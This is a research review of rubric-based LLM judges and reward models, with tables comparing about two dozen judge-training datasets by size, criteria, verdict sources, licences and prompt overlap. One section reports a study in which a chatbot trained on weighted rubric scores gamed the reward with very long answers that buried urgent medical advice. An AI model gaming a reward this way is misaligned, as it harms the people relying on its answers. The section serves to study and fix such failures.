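In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small chatbots on the prompts and rubrics from Rubrics as Rewards. Two general models, Qwen2.5-3B and gpt-oss-20B, served as judges and gave either a true/false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10 for each criterion.

Chatbots trained with ratings did better than those trained with true/false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, and in seven of eight when gpt-oss-20B was the judge. Yet gpt-oss-20B's ratings were less accurate than its true/false verdicts in all four settings where the team measured accuracy. Ratings probably helped because they produced fewer ties, and a chatbot can't learn from ties.

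The evidence is limited. Most of the differences are small, and chance alone would produce at least 10 wins in 16 about 23% of the time if the comparisons were independent. The "correct" verdicts came from a majority vote of three stronger models, one of which also graded the finished chatbots. Still, the result fits PointRubric's, where the probe that matched GPT-4o best wasn't the best reward.

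Better rubrics also seem to improve the models trained with them. Tkachenko and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3.5-9B on medical prompts, one with rubrics from Rubricon and the other with rubrics from its strongest competitor. The Rubricon version scored 4.5% higher under physicians' rubrics, and it still scored higher when judges from two other model families regraded the answers.

However, a higher rubric score doesn't guarantee a better answer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical rubrics and graded it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. The model's score on the detailed criteria for each prompt rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on criteria for getting the main decision right for the patient fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

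The trained chatbot wrote four times as much as it had before training. When told "My baby has a fever", it replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried. Two general models that compared answers without a rubric preferred the untrained chatbot's answers in 66% and 94% of cases.

The main cause was the weighted sum. Before training, the team edited answers to see how the reward would change. Naming one more relevant item, without any analysis, added 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice subtracted only 0.9. When the team kept the same criteria but gave credit only for meeting whole groups of them, training recovered about a third of the loss. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none of it.

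The team's full method rewrites each group of criteria as a single requirement and adds a condition that cancels its points, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the score on the main decision to 36.8, still well below the untrained chatbot's 54.1. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, not clinicians, graded these answers. The problem also doesn't appear everywhere. In writing and dialogue, both models that compared answers without a rubric preferred the trained chatbot.

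How verdicts are combined can matter much less when a judge only compares finished answers. Qian and colleagues tried four ways of weighting and grouping the same verdicts, and accuracy on answer pairs changed by less than two points, though they didn't test all-or-nothing groups. A rubric that does well on answer pairs still needs a separate test before anyone uses it as a reward.

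## Size and criteria coverage compared, December 2026

The table below covers 23 datasets for training judges or supplying them with rubrics. Their published sizes range from about 1,000 prompts to nearly a million examples, but the teams measure size in different units. One of the datasets is *ARES* (2026), a large collection of questions and rubrics generated automatically from existing documents.

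The table has two halves with the same rows. The first gives the amount of data, and the second gives what the examples contain and who may use them. Where a cell is marked "not stated", the repository may still give a count or a licence, so it is worth checking before relying on the data.

| Dataset | Year | Prompts | Answers or pairs judged | Criteria or rubrics | Level of the rubric | Languages |
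|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM | 2023 | Up to 52,000 | 300,000 pairs | None in the judge's input | – | English |
| JudgeLM | 2023 | 100,000 | 100,000 pairs | 4 qualities | Global | Not stated |
| SelFee | 2023 | Not stated | 178,000 examples | None | – | Not stated |
| UltraFeedback | 2023 | 64,000 | 256,000 answers | 4 aspects | Global | English |
| Auto-J | 2023 | Not stated | 3,436 pairs, 960 answers | 332 criteria | Scenario | English, Chinese translation |
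| Feedback Collection | 2023 | 20,000 | 100,000 answers | 1,000 rubrics | 20 prompts each | English |
| Preference Collection | 2024 | The same 20,000 | 200,000 pairs | The same 1,000 criteria | 20 prompts each | English |
| MultiCritique | 2024 | 10,700 | 32,100 answers | One list per prompt | Prompt | Not stated |
| Themis (Alibaba) | 2025 | 21,974 | 14,010 examples | 81 criteria | Scenario | Not stated |
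| HelpSteer3 | 2025 | About 41,000 | 81,642 answers | None | – | Several |
| Praetor | 2025 | Not stated | 224,628 answers, about 361,000 pairs | 2 to 4 criteria per prompt | Prompt | Chinese, English |
| M-Prometheus | 2025 | Not stated | 50,000 answers, 50,000 pairs, 80,000 translations | 1,000 rubrics | Shared | 5, plus translations |
| R3 | 2025 | Not stated | 13,772 examples | Mostly stock rubrics | Task | Mostly English |
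| MR3 | 2025 | Not stated | 100,000 examples | Mixed | Task | 72 |
| Rubrics as Rewards | 2025 | 40,791 | None | About 7.5 criteria per prompt | Prompt | Not stated |
| WildChecklists | 2025 | 130,000 | None described | One checklist per prompt | Prompt | Not stated |
| OpenRubrics | 2025 | Not stated | 35,600 or 74,000 examples | Usually 7 or more criteria per prompt | Prompt | Not stated |
| RubricHub | 2026 | 110,000 | None | Over 30 criteria per prompt in medicine and writing | Prompt | Not stated |
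| ARES | 2026 | 101,847 | None described | 1,108,163 criteria | Prompt | Not stated |
| RUBRIC-ARROW | 2026 | Not stated | 119,000 examples | Taken from OpenRubrics | Prompt | Not stated |
| PointRubric | 2026 | 1,042 | 4,168 answers | 6 criteria per prompt | Prompt | Not stated |
| RaR-Science-Static | 2026 | 1,500 | 3,000 answers | About 7.5 criteria per prompt | Prompt | Not stated |
| ReVeR-Traces | 2026 | 30,310 | 60,620 answers | About 4.9 criteria per prompt | Prompt | Not stated |

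| Dataset | Score descriptions | Critiques | Corrected answers | Verdicts on single criteria | Source of the verdicts | Licence | Data released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM | No | Short reasons | No | No | GPT-3.5 | Not stated | Yes |
| JudgeLM | No | Yes | No | No | GPT-4 | Academic use only | Yes |
| SelFee | No | Yes | Yes | No | ChatGPT | Not stated | Not stated |
| UltraFeedback | No | Yes | No | Score on each aspect | GPT-4 | MIT | Yes |
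| Auto-J | No | Yes | No | No | GPT-4; pairs also match human votes | Not stated | Yes |
| Feedback Collection | Yes | Yes | No | Score on one criterion | GPT-4's intended scores | Not stated | Yes |
| Preference Collection | No | Yes | No | Choice on one criterion | GPT-4's intended scores | Research only | Yes |
| MultiCritique | No | Yes | Suggested fixes | No | GPT-4 | Not stated | Not stated |
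| Themis (Alibaba) | General scale | Yes | No | Probably | GPT-4 | Not stated | Announced |
| HelpSteer3 | Five named levels | Yes | 14,461 | No | People | CC-BY-4.0 | Yes |
| Praetor | No | Yes | No | Probably | GLM-4-Air, DeepSeek-V2.5 | Not stated | "Related resources" |
| M-Prometheus | Yes | Yes | No | Score on one criterion | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's intended scores | Not stated | Yes |
| R3 | About 2,200 examples | Yes | No | No | Source labels that DeepSeek-R1 matched | Not stated | Yes |
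| MR3 | Some | Yes | No | No | Source labels that gpt-oss-120B matched | Not stated | Yes |
| Rubrics as Rewards | No | No | No | No | – | Not stated | Yes |
| WildChecklists | No | No | No | None described | – | Not stated | Yes |
| OpenRubrics | No | Yes | No | No | Source preferences that a model matched | Not stated | Yes |
| RubricHub | No | No | No | No | – | Not stated | Yes |
| ARES | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None described | – | Not stated | Not stated |
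| RUBRIC-ARROW | No | Yes | No | True or false | GPT-5-mini | Not stated | Yes |
| PointRubric | No | No | No | Yes or no | GPT-4o | Not stated | Yes |
| RaR-Science-Static | No | No | No | Yes or no | GPT-4o | Not stated | Yes |
| ReVeR-Traces | No | Yes | No | 0 or 1 on rules, 0–100 on principles | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Not stated | Yes |

CDRRM gives the size of OpenRubrics as 35,600 examples, while Liu and Wang list 74,000. The second figure is about twice the first, so Liu and Wang may have counted rubrics and judgments separately, or they may be describing a later version.

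Praetor's training examples probably contain a separate score for each criterion. When the prompt included criteria, Leng and colleagues compared their judge's scores on each one separately. The Alibaba team also recalculated overall scores after dropping some criteria, which implies a score for each one.

### Converting the sizes to one unit

A common unit makes these sizes easier to compare: one answer judged on one criterion.

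| Dataset | Published size | Calculation | Answers judged on one criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 64,000 prompts | 64,000 × 4 answers × 4 aspects | About 1,024,000 |
| ReVeR-Traces | 30,310 rubrics, 60,620 judgments | 60,620 × 4.9 criteria | About 297,000 |
| Feedback Collection | 100,000 answers | 20,000 × 5 answers × 1 criterion | 100,000 |
| PointRubric | 25,008 labels | 1,042 × 4 answers × 6 criteria | 25,008 |
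| RaR-Science-Static | 3,000 answers | 1,500 × 2 answers × 7.52 criteria | About 22,560 |
| Auto-J | 4,396 judgments | Each verdict covers a whole answer or pair | 0 |
| RubricHub | 110,000 rubrics | No verdicts | 0 |

UltraFeedback is by far the largest of these datasets, according to the counts on its Hugging Face page, but its million scores cover only four criteria. They give a judge model many training examples for truthfulness but none for new criteria that users write.

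The size gap between the Feedback Collection and Auto-J also depends on what is counted. The Feedback Collection has 23 times as many judgments (100,000 against 4,396), but its 1,000 rubrics are only three times as many as Auto-J's 332 criteria. Each rubric applies to 100 answers. Auto-J has about 13 judgments per criterion, but each criterion appears in more judgments than that on average, because GPT-4 was given several criteria at a time, such as a dozen for judging a plan.

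Pairing scored answers increases the number of examples without adding new answers. The Feedback Collection's 100,000 answers became the Preference Collection's 200,000 pairs, and pairing UltraFeedback's 256,000 answers in the same way would produce 384,000 pairs, including ties.

Counting copies also makes a dataset look larger. Praetor has 947,176 examples, but only 585,902 judgments if each pair is counted once. Leng and colleagues also give a total of 1,247,176 with ordinary instructions added, and their training settings list 926,122 examples.

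The Rubrics as Rewards data also contains duplicate questions. Zhang and colleagues removed them, leaving 17,511 questions in medicine and 16,865 in science. If they started from the full release, they removed 13% of the medical questions and 18% of the science questions.

The meaning of "rubric" also varies between datasets. *RubricEval* (2026), a test set for judges, has 20,685 "rubrics" for 4,273 instructions, but each is a single criterion. In RubricHub, a rubric is a whole list of criteria. Medicine and writing make up 43% of its prompts, and these prompts average over 30 criteria each, so the two fields alone contain more than 1.4 million criteria.

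*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) compares training data sizes without accounting for these differences. Its "scale" column lists 20,000 for a judge trained on human votes, 100,000 for Prometheus and 680,000 for the Salesforce judges. The Prometheus figure counts scored answers, while the Salesforce figure counts pairs of good and bad outputs from a judge.

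The best measure of dataset size depends on what the judge has to learn. The number of distinct criteria matters most for a judge that must apply unfamiliar rubrics. For a judge with a fixed checklist, the number of verdicts per criterion and the variety of answers judged are more useful.

Developers can add verdicts to a rubric-only dataset cheaply. Xie and colleagues paid roughly 0.064 cents per label for GPT-4o's verdicts. At that rate, judging one answer to each ARES prompt on all 1,108,163 criteria would cost about $700. Judging longer answers or requesting written reasons would cost more. Developers would also need answers of varied quality, since good answers alone would provide few examples of failed criteria.

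### Three published comparisons

The teams behind Praetor, PointRubric and ReVeR each published a table comparing their work with earlier projects.

| Comparison | What it covers | Features it checks | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praetor | 9 judges | Chinese and English, scoring and comparing, users' own criteria, judging without criteria | Size, source of verdicts, score descriptions, other languages, access to the data |
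| PointRubric | 11 training and test sets | Criteria, several answers per prompt, labels for each criterion, weighted scores | Size, critiques, languages, source of labels |
| ReVeR | 7 training datasets | Size, label-blind teacher, reasoning behind rubrics, verdicts on single answers, reasoning behind verdicts, use of programs | Labels for each criterion, score descriptions, reference answers, corrections, languages, licences |

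No project appears in all three tables. Prometheus or its data appears in the first and third, and OpenRubrics in the second and third.

In each table, the team's own work has every feature. Praetor's is the only table where another team's judge, CompassJudger-1, also has every feature. This is to be expected when a team chooses the columns to explain why its project was needed. Even if all the ticks are correct, they may be a poor basis for choosing a dataset.

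RUBRIC-ARROW is missing from the PointRubric table, although it has all four features listed there: criteria, two answers per prompt, a label for each criterion and weights. In the ReVeR table, RUBRIC-ARROW and the Feedback Collection have identical ticks, although RUBRIC-ARROW provides several verdicts on each answer and the Feedback Collection provides one score. Liu and Wang check for separate verdicts in another table, which compares systems instead of datasets.

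The ReVeR table also marks WildChecklists as having verdicts on single answers, although the paper that introduced it describes none. The released files may contain some, so developers should check them before paying to have the answers graded.

The Praetor table is the most useful of the three for someone choosing a finished judge. It shows, for instance, that Prometheus requires criteria and Auto-J doesn't accept them. But a judge can get a tick for accepting users' own criteria whether it was trained on 1,000 rubrics or a few dozen.

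### Coverage by kind of criterion

Some kinds of criterion have many rubrics but few verdicts. The table covers the datasets above and leaves out test sets.

| Kind of criterion | Rubrics without verdicts | Data with verdicts or critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | RubricHub, WildChecklists | ReVeR-Traces, RUBRIC-ARROW, PointRubric |
| Facts | Rubrics as Rewards, RubricHub, ARES | RaR-Science-Static, UltraFeedback |
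| Reasoning | Rubrics as Rewards | R3 and MR3, mostly one verdict per answer or pair |
| Style | RubricHub | Feedback Collection, ReVeR-Traces |
| Safety | No separate category in RubricHub or ARES | MR3, Praetor |
| Tool use | No separate category in RubricHub or ARES | No separate category in Praetor |
| Long conversations | Not stated | Some in HelpSteer3 |
| Professional fields | Mostly medicine | Few with verdicts on single criteria |

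Instruction following has the best coverage. About 56% of the criteria in ReVeR-Traces are hard rules, and the teacher could check many of them with a program. These labels are also among the easiest to trust because people can check them directly, for example by counting the words in an answer.

Large collections also cover facts and reasoning, but their verdicts are coarse. R3's mathematics examples record which solution is right, without separate labels for the method, arithmetic and explanation. RaR-Science-Static has such labels, but for only 1,500 questions. *ARES* has only 930 prompts in mathematics and 1,631 in coding, or 2.5% of the total.

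Style criteria are common, but PointRubric's audit found that people and models disagree about them more often than about other criteria. Training a judge on many style labels may therefore teach it one model's preferences.

About half of MR3's 100,000 examples require the judge to decide whether a text is safe. Praetor's safety prompts cover bias, ethics, violence, law-breaking and privacy. These examples are useful for training a judge to detect harmful content, but they include few prompt-specific questions, such as whether an answer about medication warns of a particular interaction.

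Open training data includes almost no examples of tool use. FARE's training data included correct and broken tool calls, but its developers didn't announce a release of that data. RuVerBench has 843 cases taken from coding agents' logs, but these cases are meant for testing. Developers could train on them but would then need another test.

Existing data also covers long inputs poorly. Deshpande and colleagues found that inputs in the Feedback Collection average 513 words, compared with 608 in GLIDER's unreleased data. The coding logs in RuVerBench average 49,400 tokens. Li and colleagues report that Auto-J's data contains only the first exchange of each conversation. *RubricEval* has more suitable material, including 1,379 instructions from conversations with several turns and 1,507 that depend on a system prompt (standing instructions from a developer), but this is again test data.

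Medicine has the most prompts of any professional field. Rubrics as Rewards, RubricHub and ARES together have about 64,000 medical prompts with rubrics, before removing any overlap. None of the three is described as recording verdicts on individual criteria. RUBRIC-ARROW probably has some of these verdicts for medical prompts, because OpenRubrics includes medical prompts. ARES has 12,439 prompts on commerce and economics but no category for law.

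Experts also write longer rubrics than models trained on open data. Tkachenko and colleagues report the average number of criteria in three test sets for professional fields:

| Test set | Experts' rubrics | Rubric writer trained on OpenRubrics |
|---|---|---|
| ProfBench | 30.5 | 11.8 |
| PRBench | 16.6 | 9.3 |
| HealthBench | 14.7 | 7.9 |

RubricHub's rubrics repeat some criteria, so a longer rubric isn't always better. But a judge trained on lists of five to eight criteria isn't trained on lists of thirty, and RuVerBench suggests that checking several criteria at once can lower accuracy.

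Language coverage is even less balanced. Praetor has 499,176 Chinese and 448,000 English examples, counting pairs in both orders. M-Prometheus adds five languages, and MR3 covers 72, most with few examples. None of the four datasets with true/false, yes/no or 0–100 verdicts on single criteria (the last four rows of the table) is described as covering other languages, though ReVeR-Traces may contain some because HelpSteer3 is one of its sources.

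### The same prompts in several datasets

Combining these datasets would add fewer new prompts than their sizes suggest, because many of them draw on the same sources.

| Source of prompts | Later training data that uses it |
|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Praetor, CompassJudger-1, OpenRubrics, R3, ReVeR-Traces |
| OpenRubrics | RUBRIC-ARROW, PointRubric, ReVeR-Traces |
| HelpSteer3 | SVR, RLBFF, ReVeR-Traces |
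| WildChat | WildChecklists, RubricHub |
| RaR-Science | RubricHub, RaR-Science-Static |
| Feedback Collection | Preference Collection, R3 |

UltraFeedback draws on older collections, including ShareGPT, UltraChat, FLAN and TruthfulQA. Li and Sun took some of EasyJudge's prompts from the last three, so the two datasets may overlap even though EasyJudge doesn't use UltraFeedback directly.

Several datasets can therefore reuse the same prompt. For example, someone types a question into ChatGPT and shares the conversation on ShareGPT. The question then enters UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scores four answers to it. OpenRubrics adds a rubric written by GPT-4.1 mini, and PointRubric rewrites that rubric and adds four new answers with labels from GPT-4o. These additions are useful, but they don't widen the range of questions.

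The Feedback Collection has also led to later datasets. Rubric Reward, a group on Hugging Face, hosts one dataset named after it and another, with about 99,900 rows, named after the Preference Collection. ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, describes a further dataset in which GPT-4 wrote better and worse critiques of the Feedback Collection's answers. The dataset's developers chose the collection because UltraFeedback and Auto-J lacked scoring rubrics and reference answers.

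The names of the sources don't show how many prompts two datasets share, since most teams took only a sample of each source. Measuring the overlap requires comparing the files, and exact matching would miss slightly reworded prompts.

Reuse can also inflate test results. RubricBench takes some of its pairs from HelpSteer3, which is also a source for ReVeR-Traces and SVR. RubricHub includes prompts from ResearchQA, which several teams use as a test. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* splits its data by answer, so the same prompt can appear in training and testing with different answers. Xie and colleagues keep all answers to a prompt in the same split, which tests more strictly whether a judge can handle new prompts.

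### Licences

HelpSteer3 has the clearest terms for commercial developers, with a CC-BY-4.0 licence and human-written critiques. An index entry for *UltraFeedback* lists the MIT licence, which is also permissive. Bagaria and colleagues report an MIT licence for HealthBench too.

UltraFeedback has an MIT licence, but using it may still raise legal questions because GPT-4 wrote its scores and critiques. JudgeLM's data also comes from GPT-4, and the JudgeLM team allows only academic use of it because of OpenAI's terms. A company that wants to train a commercial judge would need legal advice on both datasets.

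Anyone can download Auto-J's files, but it's unclear whether they may reuse them, which is another common problem. The paper's Creative Commons licence excludes commercial use, but it doesn't automatically cover the data. A listing of Li and colleagues' code repository shows no licence, and the repository's last recorded update was in January 2024.

A developer who uses a derived dataset has to check the terms of its sources as well as its own. ReVeR-Traces, for example, includes prompts from HelpSteer3, UltraFeedback and three other collections.

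### Combinations that no dataset has

Four parts from the opening example are especially useful together: a scenario, a rubric, a description of each score and a corrected answer. These datasets come closest to having all four:

| Dataset | Scenarios | Rubric | Score descriptions | Corrected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J | 58 | Yes, outside the judge's input | No | No |
| Themis (Alibaba) | 10 | Yes | One general scale | No |
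| MultiCritique | 123 task types | Yes | No | Suggested fixes for single faults |
| Feedback Collection | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| HelpSteer3 | No | No | Names of five levels | Yes |

None of these datasets has both a list of scenarios and score descriptions for each criterion. Auto-J has the scenarios but not the score descriptions. The Feedback Collection has score descriptions for 1,000 criteria but doesn't sort the criteria by type of task.

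None of them connects corrected answers to described scores, either. In the Elm Street example, changing "3 pm" to "1 pm" would raise the summary's accuracy score from 3 to 5. A dataset with both versions and both scores would show a judge which change raised the score. HelpSteer3 has the edits but no scores on each criterion before and after editing. MultiCritique links each suggested fix to a criterion but has no complete corrected answers.

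The datasets with yes/no labels also lack corrected answers. A corrected answer should change one label from "no" to "yes" and leave the others unchanged. Pairs of original and corrected answers would test whether a judge responds to the criterion it is given, which the small model in Bagaria and colleagues' study often failed to do.

Another gap is the lack of human labels on single criteria. Models supplied all the criterion labels in the training data above, although people checked 600 of PointRubric's labels and wrote HelpSteer3's critiques. The largest human-labelled set in the studies covered so far, RuVerBench, has only 2,458 cases and is a benchmark, not training data.

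### Verdicts from old models

By December 2026, newer models had replaced every OpenAI model in the table. This matters most for verdicts that depend on a model's judgment. GPT-3.5 judged PandaLM's pairs, and versions of GPT-4 judged the data for JudgeLM, UltraFeedback, Auto-J and Themis. GPT-4's verdicts matched human verdicts on only about 62% of the pairs in Auto-J's test.

The more recent labels also come from ageing teacher models. PointRubric used GPT-4o, Praetor used GLM-4-Air and DeepSeek-V2.5, and M-Prometheus used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ReVeR-Traces has the newest teacher of the group, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Labels from an old teacher can still be correct, especially for criteria as simple as naming a drug or staying within a word limit.

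Developers can replace old verdicts without rebuilding a dataset. Xie and colleagues paid about half a cent per answer, and at that price new yes/no labels for the Feedback Collection's 100,000 answers would cost roughly $480. New critiques would cost more. The CompassJudger teams already replaced many of the older verdicts this way, but they used Qwen2.5-72B, which is itself from 2024.

The answers in these datasets are harder to update than the labels. GPT-4 wrote the Feedback Collection's answers to fit a chosen score, and most of PandaLM's came from models with about seven billion parameters. New verdicts could correct the labels, but a judge trained on these answers would still learn from mistakes that current chatbots may rarely make.
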